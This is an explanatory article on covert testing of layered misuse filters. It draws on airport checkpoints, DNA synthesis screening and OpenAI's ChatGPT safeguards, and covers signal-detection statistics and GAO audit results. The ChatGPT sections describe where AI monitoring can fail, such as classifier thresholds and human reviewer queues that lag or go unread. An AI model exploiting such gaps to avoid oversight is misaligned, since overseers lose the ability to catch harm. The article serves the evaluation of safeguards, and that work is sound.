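# What covert screening tests reveal about layered human and AI misuse filters

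## What a layered misuse filter is and what a covert test of it measures

A layered misuse filter is a chain of automated and human checks meant to stop people from using a service or a place to do harm. Airports run one at security checkpoints, companies that make custom DNA run one on orders, and AI companies run one on conversations with their models. Software can examine every case at little cost, while a trained person can weigh context but gets through far fewer cases. Operators therefore tend to combine the two and save the slowest checks for cases that already look suspicious.

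A covert test is a staged attempt to get something forbidden past a layered misuse filter without its operators knowing that a test is under way. For example, an inspector carries a dummy weapon through a checkpoint, or a researcher places an order under a cover story, and the testers record whether anybody stops the attempt. The miss rate is the share of attempts that get through. It measures something narrower than the performance of the whole filter, and how much narrower depends on what a case passes through on its way.

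### Three filters

Suppose a passenger has a knife in a bag. The bag goes through an X-ray machine, and at many airports software analyses the X-ray data and raises an alarm when part of the bag resembles explosive material. A knife does not set off that alarm, so finding it depends on the screener, the officer who looks at the image. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) describes how screeners search each image and decide within seconds whether the bag is harmless or might contain a prohibited item. A suspect bag goes to a secondary search, typically a test for traces of explosives and a search by hand. The hand search is probably the hardest layer to fool, but it covers only bags that an earlier layer has flagged, so no one opens the bag if the screener misses the knife.

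The *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), from the US health department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), describes how a supplier should handle an order for a gene from a dangerous pathogen. The guidance is voluntary. The supplier should verify every customer's identity and use software to search a database for the known sequence that each stretch of the order resembles most. If that closest match belongs to an organism or toxin on the US control lists, and does not also occur in an unlisted one, the order contains a "sequence of concern". Staff should then ask what the material is for and look for evidence that the customer is a legitimate user, such as publications, a grant number or the name of a biosafety officer. If doubts remain, the supplier should refuse the order and contact the FBI.

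A knife is prohibited in anyone's bag, but a vaccine laboratory may have a legitimate reason to order a DNA sequence of concern, so whether the order is a threat depends on the customer's identity and purpose. A planted order from a real laboratory with real credentials would test the sequence check, but not whether the customer check can detect an illegitimate customer.

The third case is a user who, over several evenings, moves from asking about past shootings to planning one. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the filter around the chatbot ChatGPT as it stood that April. The company trains the model to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but to keep answering factual, historical and educational questions. Separately, automated systems look for signs of misuse in what users write and how they behave.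 These systems include classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known forbidden files.

When one of these systems flags a conversation or an account, trained reviewers assess it in light of the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, give it low priority, find a violation, or send it on for closer review. For a serious violation, OpenAI aims to disable all of the user's accounts immediately, and the user can appeal. Only some cases get a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria. If that investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police, even if the user hasn't specified a target, a means and a time.

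OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, a content moderation page updated in July 2026, also lists user reports as a way for a case to reach the reviewers, and warnings and partial restrictions as milder outcomes. In the autumn, OpenAI announced another automatic layer. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

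Timing matters more for AI filters than for airport screening. An airport checkpoint holds a bag, and a DNA supplier holds an order, until the checks are finished. A model refuses immediately, but a human reviewer usually reads a conversation after it has taken place, and OpenAI did not say in April how long a flagged conversation waits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists both blocking safeguards and monitoring under the heading "defense in depth", but only blocking safeguards can keep an answer from reaching the user.

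Anyone who runs a covert test of a layered filter has to decide beforehand whether stopping the planted conversation means a refusal, a ban or a referral to the police. The same filter could have a low miss rate for refusals and a very high one for referrals.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

At its simplest, each layer either flags a case as a threat or passes it. Flagging a threat is a hit, passing a threat is a miss, and flagging a harmless case is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of threats that the layer flags, the miss rate is one minus the hit rate, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the layer flags.

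Two other quantities depend on both the traffic and the layer. Prevalence is the share of examined cases that contain a threat. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real threats, which is roughly how often a reviewer finds that an alarm was worth checking.

A hit rate by itself is weak evidence of skill. A screener who sends every bag to secondary search has a hit rate of 100%, as Sterchi and colleagues point out, but also a false alarm rate of 100%. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment, separates the ability to tell threats from harmless cases from the readiness to say "threat". It assumes that each case gives the observer some amount of evidence for a threat, and that across many cases this evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for threats centred higher than the curve for harmless cases. The observer sets a threshold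 and says "threat" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the area lies. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.95) is about 1.64 and z(0.005) is about −2.58.

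A classifier with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.5% has a d' of 4.22, which is very good (an observer who guesses has a d' of 0), and a c of 0.47. A positive c means that the threshold leans towards "no threat". If the operator finds the false alarms too disruptive and raises the threshold until only a tenth of them remain, d' stays at 4.22 because the classifier is otherwise unchanged. The false alarm rate is now 0.05%, for which z is −3.29, so z(hit rate) is 0.93, which gives a hit rate of 82%. The criterion, c, has risen to 1.18. Misses have risen from 5% to about 18%, so covert tests before and after the change would make the filter look more than three times worse, even though the classifier is exactly as good at telling threats from harmless conversations.

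*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how online platforms use language models against abuse, cites a 2025 comparison of models as labellers of abusive content. Some models, including Flan-T5, applied the label "abusive" too rarely. Others tuned for safety on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5, applied it too often. The direction of the error held across several datasets and wordings of the task. These are old models, but their errors seem to reflect a difference in criterion, at least in part, and a test that recorded only hits would have made it look like a difference in quality.

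The formula for d' has a weak point of its own, because it assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Sterchi and colleagues tested whether this holds for baggage. They had 31 certified screeners judge 128 simulated X-ray images, half of which contained a prohibited item, once under normal instructions and once under instructions to flag more freely. If d' measured ability alone it should have stayed put. It fell when the screeners flagged more freely, both for items they knew from training and for novel ones. A related measure stayed constant:

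d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

In this formula, s is the width of the harmless curve divided by the width of the threat curve. A value of 0.6 fitted the first experiment, and a second one with 124 officers gave 0.5. The threat curve is wider, plausibly because prohibited items vary considerably in how hard they are to spot.

A screener's d' can change considerably when only their readiness to flag changes. Suppose a screener with an s of 0.6 has a false alarm rate of 2% and a hit rate of 61%, which gives a d' of 2.32. If told to flag more freely, the same screener might have a false alarm rate of 20% and a hit rate of 84%. Their d' would drop to 1.84, although their ability is the same and d_a is 1.82 both times. A gap of half a unit in d' between two tests is therefore unreliable evidence of a difference in ability if people were not equally ready to flag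 in both. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting d_a, with s set to 0.5, alongside d' unless the full curve of hit rates against false alarm rates is available.

### Why the reviewer's queue is still mostly harmless

By definition, d' and c don't depend on prevalence, but the work that reaches the human reviewers depends on it heavily. As an invented example, suppose that 10 out of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful and that the classifier has its original rates of 95% and 0.5%.

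| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 994,990 | 999,990 |
| All conversations | about 5,010 | about 994,990 | 1,000,000 |

Of about 5,010 flagged conversations, about 9.5 are harmful, so the positive predictive value is 0.19%, or one in 527. Before classification, one in 100,000 conversations was harmful, so the classifier has made harmful conversations 190 times more concentrated. But the reviewer still reads more than 500 harmless conversations for each harmful one. On a test set in which half the examples were harmful, the same classifier would have a positive predictive value of 99.5%, solely because harmful examples are more prevalent there.

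Even if a better classifier cut the false alarm rate by a factor of ten and kept the hit rate at 95%, only one flagged conversation in 54 would be harmful. For half the flagged conversations to be harmful, the classifier would have to raise only about one false alarm per 105,000 harmless conversations.

Real systems do not send everything a single classifier flags straight to a person. Kath and colleagues describe platforms that run small, fast models on all content and reserve large language models for the grey areas. If a second model with the same two rates examined the 5,010 flagged conversations, and its errors were independent of the first model's, it would pass on about 34, of which 9 would be harmful, and those 34 would be worth reviewing. But independence is a very generous assumption, because the harmless conversations that reach the second model are the ones the first mistook for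 threats, such as a novelist's murder plot, and the second will often make the same mistake.

Volume makes this worse, since the single classifier would produce about 500,000 flags across a hundred million conversations. Kath and colleagues write that human reviewers are often overwhelmed by the number of cases, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with millions of messages. In April OpenAI wrote that trained personnel assess what its systems flag, but in July it wrote that its team "may review" flagged content. The difference may only be loose drafting, but it matters to a tester because the chain may miss a case if nobody reads the flag, however good the classifier was.

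No outsider can fill in the table for ChatGPT. OpenAI reported users to the police or other authorities over 200 times between July and September 2026, but Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it did not say how many users or conversations these referrals came from. There is also no count of the dangerous conversations that led to no referral, so outsiders can't calculate a hit rate. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child exploitation cases, for the first half of 2026. That figure shows that detection of another kind of harm runs at scale, but not how much it misses. OpenAI has promised a first safety report for early 2027 but has not committed to particular metrics.

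### What a covert test adds to other evaluations

Most published evaluations of AI safeguards examine one layer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety update on two of its models, includes evaluations of the models' own behaviour when given challenging prompts and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. A classifier benchmark also examines one layer. Its makers run the classifier on examples they have labelled harmful or harmless, then calculate its hit rate and false alarm rate, which give d' and c. A benchmark can cover thousands of cases with little effort, and an engineer can repeat it after every change. But it does not measure whether anybody reads the classifier's flags or what that person then does. Its makers also choose the mix of cases, so its positive predictive value does not carry over to live traffic.

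An announced audit gives assessors more access to the organisation. In November 2026 OpenAI began to host outside assessors on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose remit includes safeguards and monitoring systems. Auditors with enough access can read procedures, question staff and go through logs, and may find that a documented layer is mostly not in use or that no one is assigned to a queue. They can't easily tell how attentive reviewers usually are, because staff know the auditors are there.

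In an open red-team exercise, testers attack the filter with the operator's knowledge, adjusting their attempts until one works. A single success proves that the filter has a hole. The share of attempts that succeed is much harder to interpret, because the testers choose each attempt for its chance of success. That share reflects their skill and patience as much as the filter, so it doesn't estimate how well the filter handles typical attacks. If the testers find no hole, there may be none, or they may have run out of time.

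A covert test is more realistic but gives up most of this control. The planted case is sent into the whole chain at its usual workload, and staff have no reason to be more careful than usual. The test also covers the handovers between layers, where a classifier may flag a conversation that no one opens, or a supplier may refuse an order and never call the FBI. The result is a miss rate for the kind of threat that the testers planted, under the conditions of those days. It does not apply to kinds of threat they left out or measure how often real attackers try. The miss rate alone also doesn't show where the failure occurred, so the testers need each layer's records. The records that ASPR recommends DNA suppliers keep for at least three years would work well. They include every sequence hit, even those that staff cleared, any follow-up, and the reasons for the final decision.

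A covert test also can't measure false alarms, because every planted case is a threat, and both d' and c require a false alarm rate. If a filter stops 70% of planted items one year and 90% the next, its staff and software may have become better at telling threats from harmless cases, or they may be flagging more of everything. The false alarm rate is often easy to estimate from ordinary traffic. Where threats are very rare, almost every flag is a false alarm, so the share of ordinary cases that a layer flags is close to its false alarm rate. The classifier in the example flags 0.501% of all conversations, against a true false alarm rate of 0.5%. This estimate is less accurate further down the chain, where threats make up more of what is left. If the reviewers in the example escalated 80% of the harmful conversations in their queue and 1% of the harmless ones, they would escalate 1.15% of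 the queue, and a tester who used that figure as the reviewers' false alarm rate would overstate it by about a seventh.

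## Reading a published failure rate

The best-known public results of covert tests come from American airports, federal buildings and DNA suppliers. Their miss rates range from about 50% to 100%. Some are based on fewer than 30 attempts, and for one, nobody has published the number of attempts, so it helps to know where each figure came from before comparing them.

### Airport checkpoints

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers at American airports. The inspector general of its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), sends undercover teams to test the checkpoints. In June 2015, officials who knew the results of one round described them to ABC News. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reports that the teams posed as passengers at dozens of the busiest airports and tried to take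 mock explosives or banned weapons through. They succeeded in 67 of 70 tests, or 96%, though ABC gave the rate as 95%, which is the figure people repeat.

The officials would not say when the tests took place, and ABC published no breakdown by item, airport or layer. In one reported case, a tester set off an alarm, but the officers who then patted the tester down did not find the fake device. The machine worked and the search failed, yet the case counts as one of the 67 failures, just like a case in which no alarm went off. A breakdown by layer would separate the two. John Roth, then the inspector general, told a House subcommittee that the failures had not surprised TSA, because its own covert tests had shown similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. That makes a freak result less likely, although "similar" leaves unclear how close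 the failure rates were.

The 2017 figure is much less certain. A source familiar with a classified report told Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, that screeners, their equipment or their procedures had failed more than half the time. When the reporters asked whether the rate was 80%, the source answered, "You are in the ballpark." The journalists therefore supplied the 80% figure, and the source had volunteered only "more than half". The figure was reported without the number of tests.

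The results of the newest undercover checkpoint tests, which the inspector general reported on in November 2025, are even more secret. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, from March 2026, the department classified a key finding as Top Secret and let 13 people see it, none of them in TSA's leadership. By March TSA had still not told the inspector general whether it agreed with the findings, and CBS had no failure rate to report. Eight months later Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation, warned against judging today's screening solely by older government findings and asked for more recent testing (Rahmanan, 2026, *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*). More recent testing exists, but the public can't see the result, so any miss rate quoted for American airports in 2026 is nine or eleven years old.

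### Federal buildings and veterans' hospitals

The figures for federal buildings are less dramatic but much better documented. The Federal Protective Service oversees about 13,000 contract guards who check visitors to federal offices. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested these guards for its report *Federal Protective Service* (2025). Its investigators tried to enter 14 buildings, each time carrying a bag that held a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife. The guards missed the item in 13 of the 27 tests. GAO had given Congress preliminary results in July 2024, so some accounts date the tests to that year.

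FPS also tests its own guards. GAO reviewed 529 records of internal tests from fiscal years 2020 to 2023 and discarded 41, for reasons such as a description that did not support the recorded outcome. In the other 488, the guards missed the item about half the time. Discarding records makes the rate less certain. Suppose the guards missed exactly half of the 488, and the 41 discarded records were all real tests. The failure rate across all 529 would be 46% if the guards caught the item in every discarded test and 54% if they missed it in every one.

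An older set of internal tests came out worse. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2010) reports that FPS ran 53 tests in six regions from July 2009 onwards, using guns, knives and fake bombs. The guards found the items in 18 tests and missed them in 35. FPS had set up this programme because GAO's investigators had just carried bomb components into all ten of the buildings they tried. GAO had planned more attempts but stopped after these ten succeeded. Two of the ten buildings had no guard at the entrance at the time, so only eight of the attempts tested the guards, and all eight got past them.

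The distinction between a failed check and a missing one is even more important for GAO's newest covert tests, which it ran in 2025 at Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) medical facilities. *Facility Security* (2026) reports that investigators entered 30 facilities with a knife in a backpack, its blade longer than federal law allows, and nobody detected it at any of them. VA policy does not require metal detectors, and 28 of the facilities had none. Another had one that was not in use. At the last facility, the detector sounded, but nobody questioned or searched the investigator. Only that test shows how staff respond to an alarm. The other 29 facilities had no metal detector in use, a gap that better training for guards would not close.

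In another 26 tests, an investigator sat in a waiting room and drank for about five minutes from a bottle labelled as vodka, which VA rules generally prohibit. Staff confronted the investigator in one test. In eight, security staff were nearby but either did not notice or did not act, and in nine, the investigators saw no security staff. The miss rate of 25 in 26 therefore combines inattention, reluctance to intervene and the absence of security staff.

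Investigators also got into non-public areas at 8 of the 16 facilities where they tried. They made these attempts when they saw an opportunity, so the 50% partly reflects how good they were at spotting opportunities. It is closer to the result of an open red-team exercise than to a miss rate.

GAO repeated the knife and alcohol results in its June 2026 testimony to Congress, *VA Medical Facility Security*. Both documents describe the same tests, but a reader who found them separately could easily mistake them for independent confirmation.

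### DNA suppliers

In July 2024, MIT professor Kevin Esvelt told a Senate committee about a covert test of DNA suppliers. With the FBI's approval, his team had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, none of which saw the full set, and 36 shipped them (Esvelt, 2024, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*).

The fragments were also legal to sell. Esvelt told the senators that everything the companies did was legal, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal analysis from April 2026, also places such fragments outside the main federal rules on dangerous pathogens. ASPR's guidance asking suppliers to check orders is voluntary. A supplier that failed this test therefore fell short of the researchers' standard but broke no rule. It can defend the sale as lawful, a kind of defense that TSA hardly has when it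 lets a mock bomb through.

The figure of 36 out of 38 is also a share of companies. A tiny supplier counts as much as the market leader, so the figure doesn't measure the share of all risky orders that would get through.

### How much a few dozen tests can support

Chance affects the result of even a well-run test. Guards who miss half of all items on average could easily miss 10 or 17 of 27 planted ones. A confidence interval gives the range of true miss rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

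The Wilson interval is a good choice for covert tests because it works with small samples and with rates near 0 or 100%. For a share p of misses in n tests, its two ends are

[p + k²/2n ± k√(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)] / (1 + k²/n)

where k is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The simpler formula in most textbooks, p ± k√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 91 to 100.5% for the 2015 airport tests, and no miss rate can exceed 100%. For 30 misses in 30 tests it gives an interval of zero width, as if 30 tests had settled the matter.

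| Test | Missed | Share missed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport checkpoints, reported 2015 | 67 of 70 | 96% | 88–99% |
| Airport checkpoints, reported 2017 | not public | "in the ballpark" of 80% | cannot be calculated |
| Federal buildings, FPS tests, reported 2010 | 35 of 53 | 66% | 53–77% |
| Federal buildings, FPS tests, 2020–2023 | about half of 488 | about 50% | 46–54% |
| Federal buildings, GAO tests, reported 2024 | 13 of 27 | 48% | 31–66% |
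| VA facilities, knife, 2025 | 30 of 30 | 100% | 89–100% |
| VA facilities, alcohol, 2025 | 25 of 26 | 96% | 81–99% |
| DNA suppliers, reported 2024 | 36 of 38 | 95% | 83–99% |

GAO's 27 tests are consistent with guards missing anywhere from a third to two thirds of items. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes independent tests and GAO ran several tests in most of the buildings. The same guards, equipment and habits may have affected several results. In the extreme case where all tests in a building come out alike, 27 tests in 14 buildings provide about as much information as 14 tests, and the interval widens to roughly 25 to 72%. The 70 airport tests have the same weakness if the teams made several attempts at each airport.

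Small samples are much better at showing that a filter is bad than that it is good. If a filter missed 1% of threats, two or more misses in 27 tests would happen only about 3% of the time. Two misses would therefore cast serious doubt on an operator's claim that its filter misses less than 1%, and GAO's investigators found 13 misses in 27 tests.

Supporting the operator's statement, on the other hand, takes a long run of clean results. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no miss in n independent tests is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for m gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This result, called the rule of three, means that after n tests without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After ten clean tests, the upper limit is about 26% by the exact formula (the rule of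 three gives 30% and is less accurate for so few tests), and after 100 it is about 3%. It takes about 300 clean tests to support "under 1%" and about 3,000 to support "under 0.1%". With a single miss, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so supporting "under 1%" takes about 470 tests in total.

The rule also works in the other direction. None of the VA's 30 knife tests ended in a catch, which is consistent with a detection rate of up to about 10%. The Wilson interval puts the limit at 11% because it also allows for error on the other side.

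Numbers like these are hard to reach when testing people. FPS took four years to accumulate its 488 usable tests. If the guards had caught every item, FPS could have concluded that its overall miss rate was below about 0.6%. But FPS has 11 regions, and with about 44 tests in each, a perfect record in one region would only have shown that the region's miss rate was below about 7%. A perfect record for one kind of item, or one guard company, would show even less if it came from only a handful of tests. A published claim that a filter "passed all tests" is nearly useless without the number of tests and the number of kinds of threat they covered.

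### Why 95% and then 80% is not a trend

In the Fortune article *TSA Airport Checks Are 'Disturbingly' Bad at Spotting Weapons*, Bach (2017) called an 80% failure rate "actually an improvement" on the 95% of two years earlier. Kerley and Cook's source, who knew the classified report, said the same. TSA may well have improved, since it had opened a training academy and changed some procedures in between, but the two percentages cannot establish that it did.

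The 2017 failure rate is hard to compare with the 2015 rate, partly because the number of tests in 2017 is missing and the 80% figure is only approximate. If the inspectors made 70 attempts and got through in 56, the interval would be 69 to 88%, just below the interval for 2015. If they made 20 attempts and got through in 16, it would be 58 to 92%, and the evidence for a real difference would be borderline.

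The bigger problem, which a full count would not fix, is that the two rounds were different tests. Each had its own inspectors, items and choice of airports, and the department has not published enough about these to show that they were comparable. A change in the items alone could produce the whole drop. Suppose screeners missed 98% of mock explosives and 70% of guns in both years. Their overall miss rate would be 95% if nine in ten of the planted items were explosives, but 79% if only a third were, even though the screeners had not improved. The real screeners may also have simply flagged more bags after the publicity of 2015, and neither leak included the false alarm rate needed to check this.

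The fall in FPS's internal miss rate, from 66% around 2009 to about half in 2020–2023, is better supported. Both counts are public, and luck alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50. However, the earlier tests covered six regions and used guns, knives and fake bombs. GAO found the later records too unreliable to report which items the testers used, so nobody can check whether the items became easier to find. Since 2022, all FPS regions have used items from a standard test kit, which should make comparisons between later years more meaningful.

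### Why a test result is not a national rate

GAO describes both of its recent sets of tests as non-generalizable, meaning that the results can't be projected onto all federal buildings or all VA facilities, because of how it picked the sites. It chose the 14 federal buildings from six of FPS's 11 regions, based on factors including public access, location, size and security level, and 11 of the 14 were high-risk. The result would understate the failure rate across all federal buildings if guards are more careful in high-risk buildings than elsewhere, and overstate it if they are busier and more hurried there. The confidence interval doesn't account for this bias, because it covers only the chance variation in a random sample, and GAO did not choose its buildings at random. Testing 140 buildings chosen in the same way would narrow the interval without reducing the bias.

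The results are still useful. GAO's 48% and FPS's own figure of about half come from different testers and different selections of buildings, so their agreement is decent evidence that guards miss a large share of planted items. The 30 VA facilities included urban and rural sites and ranged from clinics to full medical centres. All 30 missed the knife, so detection is unlikely to be common at the VA's more than 1,200 other sites, particularly as officials told GAO that VA facilities generally lack metal detectors. But that conclusion depends on knowing why the knife got through. If GAO had picked the 30 facilities at random, the count alone would have supported a national miss rate of at least 89% for that item, whatever the cause.

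### Why 750,000 catches are not a detection rate

Agencies that fail covert tests tend to respond by citing how many items they have found. Rahmanan reports that when TSA was asked about its record in November 2026, it pointed to the thousands of prohibited items its officers identify each year, and mentioned a knife in a toothpaste tube and a smoke grenade in a jar of peanut butter. FPS has a larger total. Its guards found more than 750,000 prohibited items from fiscal year 2020 through 2023, or roughly 75 a year for each building they guard.

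A detection rate is the number of items found divided by the number of items visitors brought. FPS's total of 750,000 is only the numerator, so it is equally consistent with high and low detection rates. If the guards find 99% of items, visitors brought about 758,000 and got some 7,600 past them. If the guards find half, visitors brought 1.5 million and got 750,000 through. If the guards find a tenth, visitors brought 7.5 million and got 6.75 million through.

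A change in the total also doesn't show whether the guards are improving. The total can rise because guards are paying more attention, because more people are visiting, or because an agency has added a common object to the prohibited list. It can fall because guards have grown careless or because visitors have learned to leave their pepper spray at home. Price told Newsweek that deterrence is difficult to measure. If a checkpoint deterred people very successfully, its guards would find fewer and fewer prohibited items.

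The items in the total also differ from those in a covert test. Pepper spray and many pocketknives are legal to carry in much of the country, and a visitor who forgets one in a coat pocket is not trying to hide it. Guards might find nearly all such items and still miss most of what someone has deliberately hidden. The miss rate of about half in the covert tests therefore does not imply that another 750,000 items slipped through. It is also hard to know how closely planted items resemble what real attackers bring.

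FPS could turn its total into a rate by having a second team search a random sample of the visitors whom the guards had just let through. If the team searched one in a thousand of these visitors and found 50 items, about 50,000 items had got past the guards during that period, plus any the second team missed. FPS could then get the denominator by adding those to the items the guards had found in the same period.

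## Running a covert test that can be trusted

Testers can avoid many of the problems with published miss rates by settling a few matters before the first attempt and keeping good records afterwards. In order, they should:

1. choose scenarios from an assessment of the threats
2. decide what counts as a pass and which results to exclude
3. build every planted item to the same design
4. pick the sites at random
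5. keep the test secret
6. follow each case to its final outcome
7. record which layer failed, and why
8. put somebody in charge of the fix
9. test again once the fix is in place

GAO's audit of TSA, *Aviation Security* (2019), shows what happens when testers skip some of these steps. GAO watched 26 covert tests at five airports and analysed TSA's records of about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018. The detection rates are secret, but the public version of the audit explains how TSA arrived at them.

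### Same scenarios, different results

Two TSA offices were running covert tests at the time. The Inspection office looked for weaknesses anywhere in the screening system, including its equipment and rules. The Security Operations office tested only whether officers followed existing procedures. Its roughly 80 local teams, each of airport-based TSA staff and locally recruited testers, ran a new set of scenarios every six months. Its six headquarters teams, with about 30 members in total, travelled to the larger airports and repeated some of those scenarios. Security Operations expected local and headquarters teams to record similar detection rates nationally if both did their work properly.

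Local and headquarters teams recorded similar detection rates for checked baggage. At checkpoints, the local teams recorded higher rates than the headquarters teams in all three half-year periods that GAO examined. The gap exceeded TSA's limit both for items in carry-on bags and for items on the tester's body, although it had generally narrowed by early 2018.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of airports. GAO counted local tests at every airport, while headquarters teams generally skipped the small ones, where officers may screen better or worse. But TSA had seen the same pattern before. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* reports that officers at 40 airports did worse when an outside contractor ran the tests than they had when local TSA staff ran them. The airports were the same in both sets of tests, which makes tip-offs a more likely explanation.

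GAO also found ways that officers could be tipped off to a test. At the one airport where it watched local tests, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint, which was routine there, and the officers passed all three tests. At another airport, an officer told GAO that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. Zenko notes that officials at seven of ten airports had trouble recruiting anonymous testers, and one smaller airport used new hires, the National Guard and FBI staff instead.

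A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose officers recognise a share t of the tests and find the item in every test they recognise. If they would find it in a share d of truly secret tests, the recorded detection rate is

recorded rate = t + (1 − t) × d

If the true rate is 40%, recognising one test in three raises the recorded rate to 60%. Solving for t gives (recorded rate − d) / (1 − d), so an agency with a trustworthy second team can estimate how many of its local tests leaked. The estimate is too low if some of the second team's tests also leaked. It is also wrong if the teams used items of different difficulty, as may have happened at TSA. Headquarters sent local teams a kit with some of the materials, such as simulated explosive, but the teams had to buy the rest and assemble the items themselves. TSA officials told GAO that variations in the items can make them easier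 or harder to detect.

The local results nevertheless went to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of officer performance. GAO later reported that a TSA review of the programme had found neither the local nor the headquarters results reliable enough for national analysis. TSA stopped using headquarters tests as a quality check in December 2018. In March 2020 it introduced a replacement, Index Testing, which uses specially trained teams, standard test items and a sample of airports that supports national estimates.

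### Decisions to make before the first attempt

Security Operations chose its scenarios mainly by professional judgement, concentrating on procedures that officers often got wrong. TSA's 2016 risk assessment contained 20 attack scenarios involving lanes with lighter screening for travellers TSA considers low-risk. Only one of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations tested in fiscal year 2017 used such a lane. Even accurate results could therefore have revealed very little about a route that worried TSA's analysts.

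Inspection worked from current intelligence as well as risk assessments, and considered only attacks that would kill people. It generally did not test weaknesses that TSA already understood. This is a sensible way to find new weaknesses but a poor way to measure whether screening is improving, because the scenarios keep changing. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in December 2019, the *Covert Testing and Risk Mitigation Improvement Act of 2019* (Congressional Record, 2019), would have separated these aims. It would have required TSA to run at least three projects a year to discover systemic weaknesses, plus a long-term programme with fixed scenarios to track changes in performance.

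Testers also need a written definition of a pass. GAO found that the Federal Protective Service had recorded similar outcomes of similar tests as "pass" in some cases and "fail" in others. Some narratives described guards who detected an item but did not notify officials. Without a written rule, one tester could reasonably pass such a guard for detecting the item, while another could reasonably fail the same guard for not completing the procedure.

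Exclusion rules also need to be fixed in advance, so that nobody can later drop awkward results to reach a preferred figure. Inspection writes them while designing the test. One rule excludes results from any officer already tested with the same item. When Security Operations compared local and headquarters results, it counted only the first four local tests of each scenario at each airport. An airport could run more tests for practice, but it couldn't use them to improve its average.

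For its own tests, Inspection has headquarters specialists build all the items and hide them the same way each time. Standard items make results comparable, but they become familiar, as the reused bag did. The best compromise is probably to keep the forbidden item and its placement constant while changing the bag and its harmless contents, as long as the contents don't make the item easier or harder to see.

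Inspection's statisticians work out how many airports a scenario needs and then draw them at random from the relevant size categories. In fiscal year 2016 the office ran 280 tests of a single scenario, explosive devices in carry-on bags at larger airports. If the tests were independent, 280 are enough to estimate a miss rate near 50% to within about six percentage points. Covering 30 scenarios equally well would take 8,400 tests, so a small programme may learn more from a few well-chosen scenarios than from a handful of attempts at each of many.

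### Keeping the test secret

Someone at the site usually has to know about a test, if only to prevent a dangerous reaction. TSA notifies the airport's security director and the local police. Inspection told the director only just before the test began, which left little time for word to spread. It gave its testers detailed cover stories for their trips and barred them from returning to the same airport within a set period. Before this rule, some testers had visited the same airports so regularly that officers might have recognised them.

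At the airport where GAO observed Inspection's work, testers went through two checkpoints at the same time and stopped after one round. Inspection's managers explained that once officers at one checkpoint know about a test, nobody can reliably keep the news from the others. Leaving early is expensive, because a team may fly across the country for a handful of results. But it also spreads the tests over more airports, which makes the results closer to independent.

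Testers can check afterwards how well the secrecy held. TSA already meets with the officers and their supervisors after most tests, and could ask each officer then whether and when they suspected a test. The answers would be imperfect, since an officer who has just missed a fake bomb is unlikely to admit having suspected a test. But if detection were much higher among officers who said they had suspected a test beforehand, TSA would have good reason to distrust the overall detection rate.

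From fiscal year 2018, TSA judged its airport security directors partly on whether their local detection rates stayed close to those of the headquarters teams. This gives directors a reason not to tip off staff before local tests, because doing so raises only the local rate and widens the gap. But chance can also produce a large gap at a single airport. If local and headquarters teams each run 12 tests there under identical conditions, and officers detect 60% of items on average, the two recorded rates will still differ by 25 percentage points or more about three times in ten.

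### Recording what failed and why

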